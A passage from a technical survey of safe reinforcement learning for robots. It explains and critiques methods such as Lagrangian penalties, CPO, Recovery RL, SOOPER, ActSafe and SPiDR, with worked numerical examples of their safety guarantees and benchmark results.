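| 1 | 35 | 0.20 | 35 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 51 | 0.72 | 45 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 57 | 1.35 | 41 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 50 | 1.84 | 33 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 33 | 2.00 | 27 | 1.16 |
| 6 | 13 | 1.75 | 23 | 1.03 |

The correct weight here is 1. With the standard update, the weight passes 1 in round 3 but keeps growing for as long as the cost is over the budget. By round 6 the controller is far too cautious. The weight then falls too low, and the cost exceeds the budget again.

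Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the problem in control-engineering terms. The weight is a running total of past violations, so it always lags behind the current violation. They add a term proportional to the current excess and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing. The modified update in the table adds only the first term, 0.03 × (J_c − 25). The cost still exceeds the budget for five rounds, but the total excess falls from 100 to 56, and the cost then settles near 25. When Stooke and colleagues trained a simulated quadruped to press buttons, the standard update made the cost oscillate throughout training, and their version damped the oscillations.

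Proofs that the Lagrangian method works apply to the controller it eventually reaches. They typically require the penalty weight to change more slowly than the controller, so the robot may run many controllers that exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

Starting with a large weight doesn't solve this. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried a starting weight of 1,000 on a very simple simulated robot. The robot stayed within the budget but could lose a lot of reward. The weight also has to come down eventually, and the robot may learn something dangerous afterwards. In one of their tests, a simulated four-legged robot roughly kept to its budget until it learned to run, at around the 350th update. Its cost then rose faster than the weight could adjust.

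A fixed penalty is no easier to choose. On the same task, a penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to very high costs, while a penalty of 5 produced a controller that never earned any reward.

### Constrained policy optimization

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimization (CPO) to keep every controller close to the budget during training. CPO calculates a new weight from scratch at each update instead of keeping a running total.

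The algorithm first runs the current controller π_k for several episodes. From these it estimates the advantage of each action, which is how much more reward (A_r) or cost (A_c) the action leads to than the controller's usual behaviour. It then looks for a new controller π that solves

maximize E[A_r(s, a)] subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ

where D measures how much the two controllers' action probabilities differ. The limit δ is necessary because all the data come from states that the old controller visited. A very different controller would visit other states, where the estimates could be badly wrong. If the current controller is so far over the budget that no small change can fix it, CPO ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces the cost.

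Achiam and colleagues prove that the new controller satisfies

J_c ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new controller has in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cost can never be more than 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. With these values, the theorem therefore rules out nothing. They also derive an update that would satisfy the budget exactly, but its steps would be too small to be practical. Both results assume exact averages, whereas the algorithm has to estimate them from a limited number of episodes.

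CPO performed better in its first tests than the theorem guaranteed. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO brought the average cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, while the Lagrangian method often exceeded the limit or became too cautious. CPO remains a starting point for newer algorithms such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

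### The Safety Gym comparison

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gave researchers a common set of simulated tasks for testing such claims. (Safety-Gymnasium, mentioned earlier, is its successor.) *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes the tasks and compares five algorithms on them. The three robots are a simple one that turns and drives, a two-wheeled car and a quadruped called Doggo. Each has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, at two levels of difficulty, which makes 18 tasks. The dangers include forbidden zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects, and their layout changes every episode. The limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps.

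The table shows averages over all 18 tasks, relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost. TRPO is another such algorithm.

| Algorithm | Reward at the end | Cost above budget at the end | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
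| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed about 98% of the excess cost but also lost most of the reward. CPO earned more reward but still far exceeded the cost limit, which contradicts the 2017 result. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors on harder tasks. Their version of CPO also omitted a learned failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues had used to add a safety margin. The comparison used hand-tuned settings and three runs per task, so it is not conclusive for either method.

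The two Lagrangian methods failed to learn the Doggo tasks, earning 0% and 5% of PPO's reward, though this is not visible in the averages. The robots mostly kept to the budget without doing anything useful, like the HoneyBadger that learned to stand still.

Even a run that met the budget exactly throughout training would include 250,000 unsafe steps for the two simpler robots, which trained for 10 million steps, and 2.5 million for Doggo, which trained for 100 million. According to Ray and colleagues, algorithms like these, which discard old data, have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

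Adjustable penalties have since worked under gentler conditions on a real robot, the slow-walking 60 kg quadruped described earlier. The next section describes how Wendl and colleagues compare their algorithm, SOOPER, with methods from this family.

### Learning to predict danger

With a penalty on the average cost, the robot learns about danger only after encountering it. A danger estimate, usually called a safety critic, rates each action before the robot takes it. The critic is a neural network Q_risk(s, a) that estimates how likely the robot is to fail later if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current controller.

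The network learns in the same way as the Q function in the first section, with failures in place of rewards. For each recorded step from s to s′, the algorithm shifts Q_risk(s, a) towards

c + (1 − c) γ_risk Q_risk(s′, a′)

where c is 1 if s is a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure therefore has a danger of 1. A state that leads straight to it has a danger of γ_risk, the state before that has γ_risk², and so on. In this way the network learns to recognize the approach to a failure as well as the failure itself.

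Because of the discount γ_risk, the estimate is lower than the true probability of failure. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) used γ_risk = 0.8 in one task and treated actions with a danger above 0.3 as unsafe. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a danger of 0.8⁵ = 0.33, which is above the threshold, while one that is six steps away has a danger of 0.26, which is below it. The values they used on a real robot, 0.55 and 0.05, also give about five steps of warning. A larger γ_risk would give an earlier warning, but if it is too large, the estimate is high almost everywhere and doesn't separate safe states from unsafe ones.

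### Recovery RL

Recovery RL uses the danger estimate to switch between two controllers. The task policy optimizes only for reward. If the estimated danger of its proposed action is above the threshold, a recovery policy acts instead, choosing actions that minimize the estimated danger. The recovery policy serves as the fallback does in a safety filter, but the robot learns it from data and nothing guarantees that it works.

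The robot needs examples of failure before it starts, so Thananjeyan and colleagues caused some deliberately. In the navigation tasks, they placed the robot at various points and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In the block tasks, they guided the gripper towards the target block and added random noise when it got close. They used these recordings to train the danger estimate and the recovery policy, and continued to train both afterwards.

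The task policy also has to learn despite interruptions like those that slowed the quadrotor's learning in the previous section. When the recovery policy takes over, Recovery RL records the task policy's proposed action as if the robot had taken it, along with the result of the recovery policy's action. The task policy then learns that proposing a dangerous action leads to a detour. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

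Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks and on a da Vinci surgical robot. The real robot had to use camera images to move the tip of its arm to within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. They scored each method by adding 1 to both its number of successes and its number of violations, then dividing the first by the second. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and about three times higher on the real robot, where each method had three runs.

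This score is a poor guide to how many failures to expect. A robot with 99 successes and 1 violation scores 100/2 = 50, and so does one with 999 successes and 19 violations. There were almost no violations on the two simplest navigation tasks, and the table shows where they came from on the other tasks. The ranges cover two versions of the recovery policy, one that chooses actions directly and one that plans with a learned dynamics model.

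| Task | Recorded steps before learning | Of which with a violation | Later violations with the recovery policy already in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% to 86% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58% to 72% |
| Removing a block | 20,000 | 363 | 95% to 98% |
| Removing a block beside a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 27% to 55% |
| Real surgical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

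A high percentage in the last column means that the estimate usually detected the danger, but either too late or with a recovery policy that couldn't prevent the failure. On the real robot, the estimate missed every violation. A better recovery policy wouldn't have prevented them, because the recovery policy was never in control when the arm touched something.

The recovery policy mattered more in the block tasks, where planning with a learned model worked much better than choosing actions directly. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning makes up for some of the errors in the danger estimate.

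Fairly few recorded failures can be enough. In the first block task, 1,000 recorded steps worked well, and only about 18 of them would have included a violation if violations were as common as in the full set. Performance fell with fewer recorded steps and was much worse without any training beforehand.

### Overestimating danger on purpose

A danger estimate can be wrong about an action that does not appear in the data. If the network happens to assign it a low value, the robot will consider it safe and may try it. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deal with this by making the estimate deliberately pessimistic. They add a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

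α × (average Q_risk of recorded actions − average Q_risk of actions the current controller would choose)

Minimizing this term lowers the estimated danger of recorded actions and raises the estimated danger of actions the controller now prefers. The two averages largely cancel where the controller still behaves as it did in the data. When it starts to favour new actions, their estimated danger goes up until the robot has evidence about them.

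The algorithm draws up to 100 actions from the controller and takes the least dangerous one, even if all of them are above the danger threshold. It has no separate recovery policy. The threshold becomes stricter after a batch of episodes with many failures.

In five simulated tasks, including one where a quadruped had to walk without falling, this method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier methods for safe exploration. The quadruped started with a controller that could stand. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that a robot learning from scratch has to fail a few times if its only information about danger is a signal that it has failed. Even when they set the permitted failure probability to zero, there were still quite a few failures, mainly because the danger estimate was inaccurate early in training. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about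 500 episodes of up to 500 steps each. At the HoneyBadger's 40 actions a second, that would be up to 1.7 hours of movement.

They also prove limits on failures during training. If the permitted failure probability shrinks in proportion to 1/√t as training goes on, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the training time, so four times as much training at most doubles the limit. Another result limits the failure probability after each update, but this limit contains the same extra term as the theorem for CPO and is similarly weak for realistic values.

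### Learning to go back to the start

Some mistakes leave a robot undamaged but stuck, so a person has to step in. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) jointly trains a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that returns the robot to its starting point for the next attempt. The algorithm estimates how well the reset policy will succeed from each state. If the forward policy is about to enter a state from which a return looks doubtful, the algorithm aborts the attempt and the reset policy takes over.

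This method is a learned version of Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement that a rover must be able to get home. It needs no map or model, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot can return. An ensemble of networks estimates the chance that the robot can return, and disagreement among the networks can trigger an abort in unfamiliar states. As the reset policy improves, the forward policy can go farther, so the robot practises easier parts of the task first.

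Eysenbach and colleagues report that the method can greatly reduce manual resets and actions that lead to irreversible states. The remaining failures are likely to come early, before the reset policy has learned what it can undo. Thananjeyan and colleagues object that a full return to the start can be inefficient or impractical, and their recovery policy only has to reach a nearby safe state. Ray and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that forbidding irreversible actions also forbids useful ones, such as cutting vegetables.

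SAILR, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), starts with a backup policy and switches to it when that would lower the estimated danger by more than a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05. If the proposed action has an estimated danger of 0.10 and the backup's action has 0.02, the difference is 0.08, so the backup takes over. If the two dangers were 0.32 and 0.30, the proposed action would go ahead, because switching would lower the danger by only 0.02. Recovery RL with a threshold of 0.3 would switch in that case.

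When the backup takes over, the learner's episode ends with a penalty, so any standard algorithm can learn to avoid triggering the backup. The finished controller should then rarely need it, as with the penalty in CBF-RL.

SAILR's guarantee covers both training and use, provided that the intervention rule meets certain requirements and the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal controller for the modified task. During training, the robot fails when the backup controller can't rescue it or when the danger estimate triggers the backup too late. If someone can supply a good backup, the robot doesn't have to learn about danger by failing.

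### When no certificate can be computed

The main argument for these methods is that they work on problems the certified methods can't handle. Each camera image on the surgical robot contained 48 × 64 × 3 = 9,216 numbers, while the largest system in the earlier section on regions of guaranteed recovery had six state variables. The only information about danger that a danger estimate needs is whether a failure has occurred, such as a block toppling, so the designer doesn't have to model how blocks topple. Bharadhwaj and colleagues add that learning complex skills without any failures is probably impossible, since even people and animals learn from failures.

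The strength of this argument depends on how much harm a failure does. If a robot knocks over some blocks, somebody can stack them again, and a method that halves the number of spills is worth having. The argument is much weaker for a robot that can break itself or injure someone. Deliberate failures are also harder to arrange for some robots. An arm can slowly touch a plastic obstacle 600 times, but few owners would let a humanoid fall 600 times to collect data. The falls can be simulated instead, but the real robot may fall differently.

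Recent work has not removed this limitation. Zhang and colleagues report that recordings of failures and near misses during contact are scarce for the newest robot models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. *SafeExplorer*, mentioned in the first section, again relies partly on hand design.

Safety data can also come from sources other than the same robot's failures. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) also develops methods that keep the robot close to states from which it has already completed the task, transfer a recovery policy from other tasks, or call a person when the controller is uncertain. Recovery RL's danger estimate could also be used to call a person, as Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest, since it gave a warning before the failure in most of their tasks. The person would have to react quickly, because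 at 40 actions a second, a warning five steps ahead gives them an eighth of a second.

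## Exploring with a learned model and a cautious fallback policy

SafeMPC and SageDynX, described earlier, use a learned dynamics model to make a new plan before every action. The methods in this section instead use such a model to train a controller, usually a neural network, between episodes. They define safety as keeping the expected cost of an episode within a budget d.

### The best controller may not look safe yet

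Suppose a delivery robot has a budget of 25 and three candidate controllers. The table gives each controller's worst-case cost, which is its highest expected cost under any dynamics that fit the data so far.

| Controller | Reward | Worst-case cost at first | Worst-case cost after trying the ramp slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Ramp, slowly | 7 | 20 | 12 |
| Ramp, at full speed | 18 | 40 | 22 |

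A learner that always picks the best controller within the budget takes the long route every time. It learns nothing about the ramp, so the third controller never qualifies. Trying controllers that might earn a high reward doesn't help, because driving slowly up the ramp could never earn much. Before it can use the best controller, the learner has to give up 3 units of reward to find out how well its wheels grip the slope.

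SafeOpt solves this problem by keeping a list of safe settings, which is impractical for a neural network.

### ActSafe explores before it pursues reward

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) divides learning into two stages. First, for a fixed number of episodes, the robot's only reward is the model uncertainty σ(s, a) at each state and action it visits, so it runs the safe controller from which it should learn the most. In the second stage, it maximizes the task reward, again using only controllers that can be shown to be safe using the model.

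In the theoretical version, a new controller π joins the safe set if some controller π′ already in the set satisfies

worst-case cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d

where D limits how much the costs of the two controllers can differ. If their actions differ by u at every step of a T-step episode, and u is small, then

D = T × (L_c u + T C L_f u / s)

Here L_c and L_f limit how fast the cost and the dynamics can change, C is the highest cost of a single step, and s is the standard deviation of the noise. With T = 100, s = 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, D is about 100,000 × u. If π′ has a worst-case cost of 15 and the budget is 25, π can be added only if its actions differ from those of π′ by less than 0.0001. The practical version instead computes a pessimistic cost for each candidate directly and requires it to be within the budget.

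The theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every controller ActSafe runs keeps its expected cost within the budget, and that after a finite number of exploratory episodes the algorithm finds a controller almost as good as the best one it could reach by enlarging the safe set step by step. But the number of episodes in the proof grows with T⁶, where T is the length of an episode, so doubling T multiplies that number by at least 64.

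The first tests of ActSafe, a method by As and colleagues, used Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and cart-pole. ActSafe broke no safety limits in ten episodes of exploration, while a version that relied on the model's mean prediction did. ActSafe's caution reduced the final reward.

They then used an ensemble of world models to control simulated robots from camera images. ActSafe violated the safety constraints much less than CPO and two other methods, although one of those, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. On tasks where the robot received a reward only at the goal, a version without the exploratory stage did far worse. However, every method began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which violations didn't count, because an untrained neural network cannot predict which actions are dangerous. At the HoneyBadger's 40 actions a second, that would be 83 minutes of unprotected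 movement.

### How SOOPER decides when to switch

Wendl and colleagues point out that a robot that explores first spends time learning behaviour irrelevant to its task, and that its performance in the meantime can be arbitrarily bad. Their algorithm, SOOPER, learns the task from the first episode and relies on a cautious controller, the prior policy, to keep the robot safe.

The prior policy can be slow or clumsy, but it must stay within the budget under every dynamics function that the designer considers possible. It can come from a simulator or recorded data, as the next section describes.

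SOOPER estimates what it would cost to take an action a in state s and then follow the prior policy for the rest of the episode:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ σ(sₜ, aₜ))]

The expectation uses the model's mean prediction. Finding the worst possible dynamics would take too much computation, so the term λσ adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. With a large enough λ, Q is at least as high as the true cost.

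Before each action, SOOPER adds this estimate to the cost that the robot has already incurred in the episode:

cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

If the inequality holds, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the prior policy takes over until the episode ends.

The table shows a hypothetical race car with a budget of 5 and γ = 0.99. The car is learning to reach a goal behind some tyres, and its prior policy drives slowly around them.

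| Step | Cost so far | Predicted future cost | Uncertainty penalty | γᵗ | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, open floor | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | Continue |
| 20, fast curve | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 4.1 | Continue |
| 40, gap between tyres | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 0.67 | 5.2 | Switch |
| 40, in a later episode | 1.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 4.2 | Continue |

At step 40 the car proposes to drive through the gap. The total is 1.9 + 0.67 × (2.6 + 2.4) = 5.2, so the prior policy takes over and steers around the tyres. Several episodes later, the model has more data from nearby and the penalty has fallen from 2.4 to 0.8. The same action now passes, although its predicted cost without the penalty hasn't changed.

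Switching to the prior policy keeps the expected cost within budget because each check accounts for a switch at the next step. When the car passed the check at step 39, the total included the cost of that action followed by the prior policy, so switching at step 40 keeps the expected cost below 5. The car can also switch at step 0 because the prior policy meets the budget on its own.

The check also lets the robot go where the prior policy would never take it, as long as enough of the budget remains to get out.

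The value of λ in the proof is extremely cautious. It is

λ = C × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) β/s

where n is the number of state variables and C is again the highest cost per step (or the kernel's maximum, if that is larger). With C = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and s = 0.1, λ is 5,940. A model uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to the estimate, even though the discounted cost can never exceed 100. The robot would hardly ever leave the prior policy. When Wendl and colleagues varied λ on a simulated cart-pole, higher values met the budget more reliably and lower values earned more reward.

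### Training in a model where the switch ends the episode

SOOPER improves its controller between episodes by training it in the learned model, where unsafe behaviour does no harm. If the controller were trained without the check, it might learn to race through the gap for a reward of 60. But on the real floor, the prior policy would take over before the gap, and the car would receive much less reward.

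Each simulated episode therefore ends as soon as the check fails, and the controller receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that state. Suppose this estimate is 30 at the gap. The controller learns to take another approach if it passes every check and earns 45, but handing over is the best choice if every alternative earns less than 30. SAILR works similarly, except that the designer chooses the penalty for handing over.

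With this change, the learner no longer has to handle a constraint, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings in tests on the simulated cart-pole and race car, costs stayed high. With the endings, costs fell and the robot used the prior policy less and less.

To encourage exploration, SOOPER adds a bonus for model uncertainty to the reward. Uncertainty then makes an action more attractive but also more likely to fail the check. Together, these effects draw the robot to unfamiliar states near the limit of what the check currently allows. The data it gathers there lower the penalty and enlarge the set of safe controllers, without a separate exploratory stage. The size of the bonus needs tuning. On the cart-pole, too small a bonus left the safe set too small, and too large a bonus wasted episodes on exploration.

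### What SOOPER guarantees

The first theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes a suitable prior policy, bell-shaped noise, and known limits on how fast the dynamics and costs change. It also assumes a known value of B, which engineers cannot supply here or in safe Bayesian optimization.

The second theorem concerns regret, the reward lost compared with the best safe controller because the robot did not yet know the dynamics. Over N episodes, the total regret is at most a constant times

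Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures the most that the data could reveal about the dynamics. If Γ stayed the same, four times as many episodes would only double this limit, so the average loss per episode would halve. In fact Γ grows with the amount of data, and an increase of just 22% would double the limit again and cancel the gain. For kernels where Γ grows slowly enough, the average loss still shrinks towards zero eventually, but the theorem doesn't promise that this will happen within a practical number of episodes.

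This guarantee differs from ActSafe's, which covers only the final controller. A limit on regret would benefit a warehouse robot that has to do useful work while it learns, but a robot with a week set aside for training might not need one.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The simulated tests used five tasks, including a cart-pole, a walking humanoid and a race car. Wendl and colleagues trained each prior policy with the wrong physics, such as the wrong pole length, and then continued learning with the right physics. They compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard methods for expected-cost budgets, one of them primal-dual. All methods started from the same prior policy.

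SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget on all five tasks. Wherever another method also met the budget, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more. The budget was usually checked against an average over 128 runs, so individual runs may have exceeded it. The definition of a violation also varied. For the humanoid, a violation meant moving a joint beyond its limits, so these results don't show how often the humanoid fell.

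In further tests, SOOPER learned to swing up the cart-pole from 64 × 64 camera images and improved a prior policy trained only on recorded data. It also stayed within its budgets when random disturbances changed each action by up to an eighth of its full range, although the prior policies had been trained without disturbances.

Another experiment shows the advantage of a fallback policy that can already do part of the task. A simulated robot had to reach a goal with half the radius of the one its prior policy had trained on. SAILR, whose hand-written fallback only braked, stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER, whose fallback kept driving towards the goal. Two versions that trained their main controller from scratch failed to learn the task in 200 episodes.

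The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that received 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its motors and in the cameras that tracked it. The prior policy came from a simulator. Over five training runs with different random seeds, SOOPER finished with about twice the prior policy's reward and met the constraint throughout learning. It also improved on a second prior policy, which Wendl and colleagues had trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

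These are good results for a robot learning at speed in the real world. But the penalty for a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so gently touching a tyre added little. The car could also survive its mistakes, so the test doesn't show that the same margins would be enough for a robot that couldn't.

### Switching back and forth

SOOPER abandons the rest of an episode after a single failed check, which can waste a lot of time on a long task. *SEVI* instead switches to a recovery policy and then returns to the task. With SEVI, a real robot learning to insert a USB plug succeeded 84% of the time after 175 minutes, and each insertion took 7.6 seconds. SQRL, an earlier method based on a learned danger estimate, reached 69% and took 11.4 seconds. Early in training, SEVI's robot sometimes switched policies repeatedly because the task policy kept proposing actions that the method rejected. This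 became less common as the task policy improved.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) blends the learning controller with a safe one to avoid abrupt switches between them, which it argues make the robot's motion less predictable and can destabilize learning. On a real cart-pole, the method ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small and inexpensive computer, and relied on the safe controller less over time. Blending requires little computation during movement, but the designer must first compute and certify a region from which the robot can recover.

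### Requiring safety in every sampled model

SOOPER's penalty raises the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain, even if none of the plausible dynamics would cause a failure there. Vignola and colleagues replace the penalty with M complete dynamics functions drawn at random from a Gaussian process. Their algorithm looks for the controller with the highest predicted reward among those whose expected cost is within the budget, with some margin, under all M functions.

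The method works because, if M is large enough, at least one sampled function is probably close to the truth. The learner doesn't know which one, so it has to satisfy them all. The margin covers the remaining difference. If the best sample is within a distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, the margin is

Δ = ζ √n T² C / s

with the same symbols as before. In a 100-step episode with two state variables, C = 1 and s = 0.1, Δ is about 141,000 × ζ. Keeping the margin down to 5 units of cost would require a sample within 0.000035 of the truth.

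As the robot collects data, the algorithm corrects its samples. If a sampled function predicts that a car can brake at 2.6 m/s², but the confidence bounds have narrowed to between 1.9 and 2.1, the algorithm changes the prediction to 2.1. As long as the bounds contain the true value, this correction never moves a sample farther from it. The samples become more alike, and more controllers pass in all of them.

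### How many samples the proof needs

The required number of samples is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

The exponential is a lower bound on the probability p that a single sample is close enough. The probability that all M samples miss is at most (1 − p)ᴹ, and the formula keeps this below δ. The small-ball exponent φ depends on the kernel and on ζ. With φ = 2, a function drawn from a zero-mean Gaussian process stays within ζ of zero everywhere with probability e⁻², or about 14%. The table uses B = 1, φ = 2 and δ = 0.05.

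| State variables n | Probability p for one sample | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67% | 444 |
| 4 | 0.0045% | About 66,000 |
| 6 | 0.00003% | About 10 million |

For two state variables, the exponent is 2 × (0.5 + 2) = 5, so p = e⁻⁵ = 0.0067 and M = 444. Each extra state variable multiplies the number of samples needed by about 12, because a sample has to predict all the variables well at once. These figures are optimistic, since φ rises as ζ shrinks. If an accuracy like the one in the last example raised φ to 10, two state variables would need about 4 billion samples.

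Vignola and colleagues describe the formula as a worst-case limit and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. They used 30 samples with Gaussian processes and five with neural networks.

### Exploring only when necessary

The sampling method also differs from SOOPER in how it encourages exploration. SOOPER adds a bonus to the reward, while the sampling method requires the total model uncertainty along the predicted path to reach a threshold. With a threshold of 3, the learner can use the controller with the best reward if its path would pass through 4 units of uncertainty, but must choose a more informative controller if it would pass through only 1. When no safe controller can reach the threshold, the robot has little left to learn from safe behaviour, and exploration ends.

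The paper's safety guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The factor of 2 accounts for two possible failures, wrong confidence bounds and having no sample close to the truth. A second theorem shows that exploration ends after finitely many episodes, with a controller close to the best one the robot could reach safely. Unlike SOOPER's regret theorem, it doesn't limit the reward the robot loses while exploring.

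### Thirty samples, or five

In simulations with Gaussian processes, the method learned to swing up a pendulum and a cart-pole with near-optimal reward and did not violate the budget in any of five training runs. A version that required safety only in the average model violated the budget on both tasks. On the pendulum, the method also learned faster than ActSafe, which only explored for its first three or five episodes.

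The proof covers a version that keeps each sampled function for the whole episode, but the main experiments drew a fresh prediction error at every step as a shortcut. The same approximation would make PILCO underestimate the drift caused by a bent axle. When Vignola and colleagues compared the two versions, neither violated the budget and their rewards were similar. A third version, which drew new functions after every episode, had small violations on the cart-pole.

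For larger tasks, they replaced the sampled functions with an ensemble of five neural networks and required safety according to every network. They tested this on five simulated tasks, including a humanoid and a quadruped, with 25 training runs per task. The method met the budget in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER, the competing safe method, which started from the same recorded data. In a separate test on the cart-pole, larger ensembles left a wider safety margin but earned slightly less reward.

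Vignola and colleagues also tested the method on a race car like the one in the SOOPER experiment. To compensate for delays, the controller received several past measurements at once, so its input had 45 numbers. The researchers first trained the networks on 25,000 recorded steps from a safe but mediocre controller. The car then learned for 75 episodes in each of three training runs. The budget was 15 units of kinetic energy lost in collisions, enough to allow minor contact with the tyres. The car improved on its initial reward and stayed within the budget, while a version that used the average of the five networks lost more energy in collisions.

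### Average costs, resets and overconfident networks

All three algorithms limit only the expected cost, so they still permit rare disasters. SOOPER's running check can respond to cost that has built up gradually, but one hard collision may exceed the whole budget before the prior policy can act. Discounting also makes the check less strict late in an episode. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both identify limits on individual states as future work.

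Each episode must also begin from one of the usual starting states. In the sampling experiment, the car had to return to its start 75 times in every training run. Returning is a small inconvenience with a model car but much harder for a drone inspecting a bridge. Prajapat and colleagues' algorithm, SageDynX, avoids resets but has to solve a planning problem before every action.

The proofs also require well-calibrated confidence bounds, which an ensemble may not provide. Suppose an ensemble's five networks all learned from a car driving on a dry floor, and somebody spills water in the gap between the tyres. The networks may all predict good grip there. SOOPER would then add almost no uncertainty penalty, and the sampling method would classify the same controller as safe in all five models. Wendl and colleagues found ensemble uncertainty reliable in their experiments, but that evidence covers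 only the conditions they tested.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) offers a partial remedy. Its method compares the model's predictions with what the robot observes as it moves, and makes the safety filter more cautious when the errors grow. On a real Franka arm, it switched to the safety policy earlier than the methods it was compared with and rescued a run that would otherwise have failed. The robot still has to detect the error while it can recover. The simulated version also learned its safety estimate from 3,000 scripted runs, of which 1,286 ended in failure.

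## Where the first safe controller comes from: simulation, recorded data and people

Most of the methods described so far need a safe starting point, such as SOOPER's prior policy. Designers get it from a simulator, from recordings of a robot at work, or from a person who can take over. A mistake in the starting point undermines every guarantee that depends on it.

### Training in many simulators at once

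A robot can fall repeatedly in simulation without breaking anything. The danger comes when the controller first runs on real hardware, which behaves differently from the simulator. This difference is called the sim-to-real gap, and the usual remedy is domain randomization. Engineers choose a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, such as friction or mass, draw many random combinations, and train one controller in all the resulting simulators. If the task has a cost budget, the controller must stay within it on average across these simulators.

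A controller can meet a cost budget on average and still be dangerous in one condition. Suppose its expected cost is 5 on a dry floor, 10 on a dusty one and 60 on a wet one. The average is 25, which meets a budget of 25, but on a real wet floor the expected cost is more than twice the budget.

The simulators may also share an error. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a fast action and a slow one. Suppose the fast action leads to trouble 60% of the time in every simulator and 70% of the time on the real robot, while the slow one does so 50% of the time in every simulator and 60% on the real robot. If the limit is 60%, the learner picks the fast action because it earns more reward, and then exceeds the limit on the real robot, even though the simulated probabilities were only ten percentage points too low.

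Widening the ranges does not reliably help. On a simulated race car, As and colleagues varied the throttle setting first between 0.4 and 0.6 and eventually between 0.1 and 0.9. The controller still broke the limit when they moved it to a more realistic simulator.

### Penalizing actions on which simulators disagree

SPiDR, short for "sim-to-real via pessimistic domain randomization", changes one thing in this procedure. At every simulated step, it takes the current state and action and computes the next state in n randomly drawn simulators. It then adds a penalty to the cost:

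c(s, a) + λ v(s, a)

Here v is the variance of the n predictions, summed over the state variables. SOOPER uses a similar penalty, but with learned models instead of simulators.

Four simulators might predict that a gently braking car will be moving at 2.00, 2.02, 1.98 and 2.00 m/s a moment later. The variance is 0.0002, which gives a penalty of 0.009 with λ = 45, a value that worked on a real race car. In a fast turn they might predict 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0 m/s, which raises the penalty to 0.9. That is almost as much as an actual violation in a task where each violation counts as 1, so the controller learns to avoid fast turns unless it has budget to spare. In simulated tests, eight simulators were enough to keep violations within the budget, and they added little to the training time.

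The theorem behind SPiDR guarantees that the real expected cost stays within the budget if the penalty is always at least

(γ L_C / (1 − γ)) × D(s, a)

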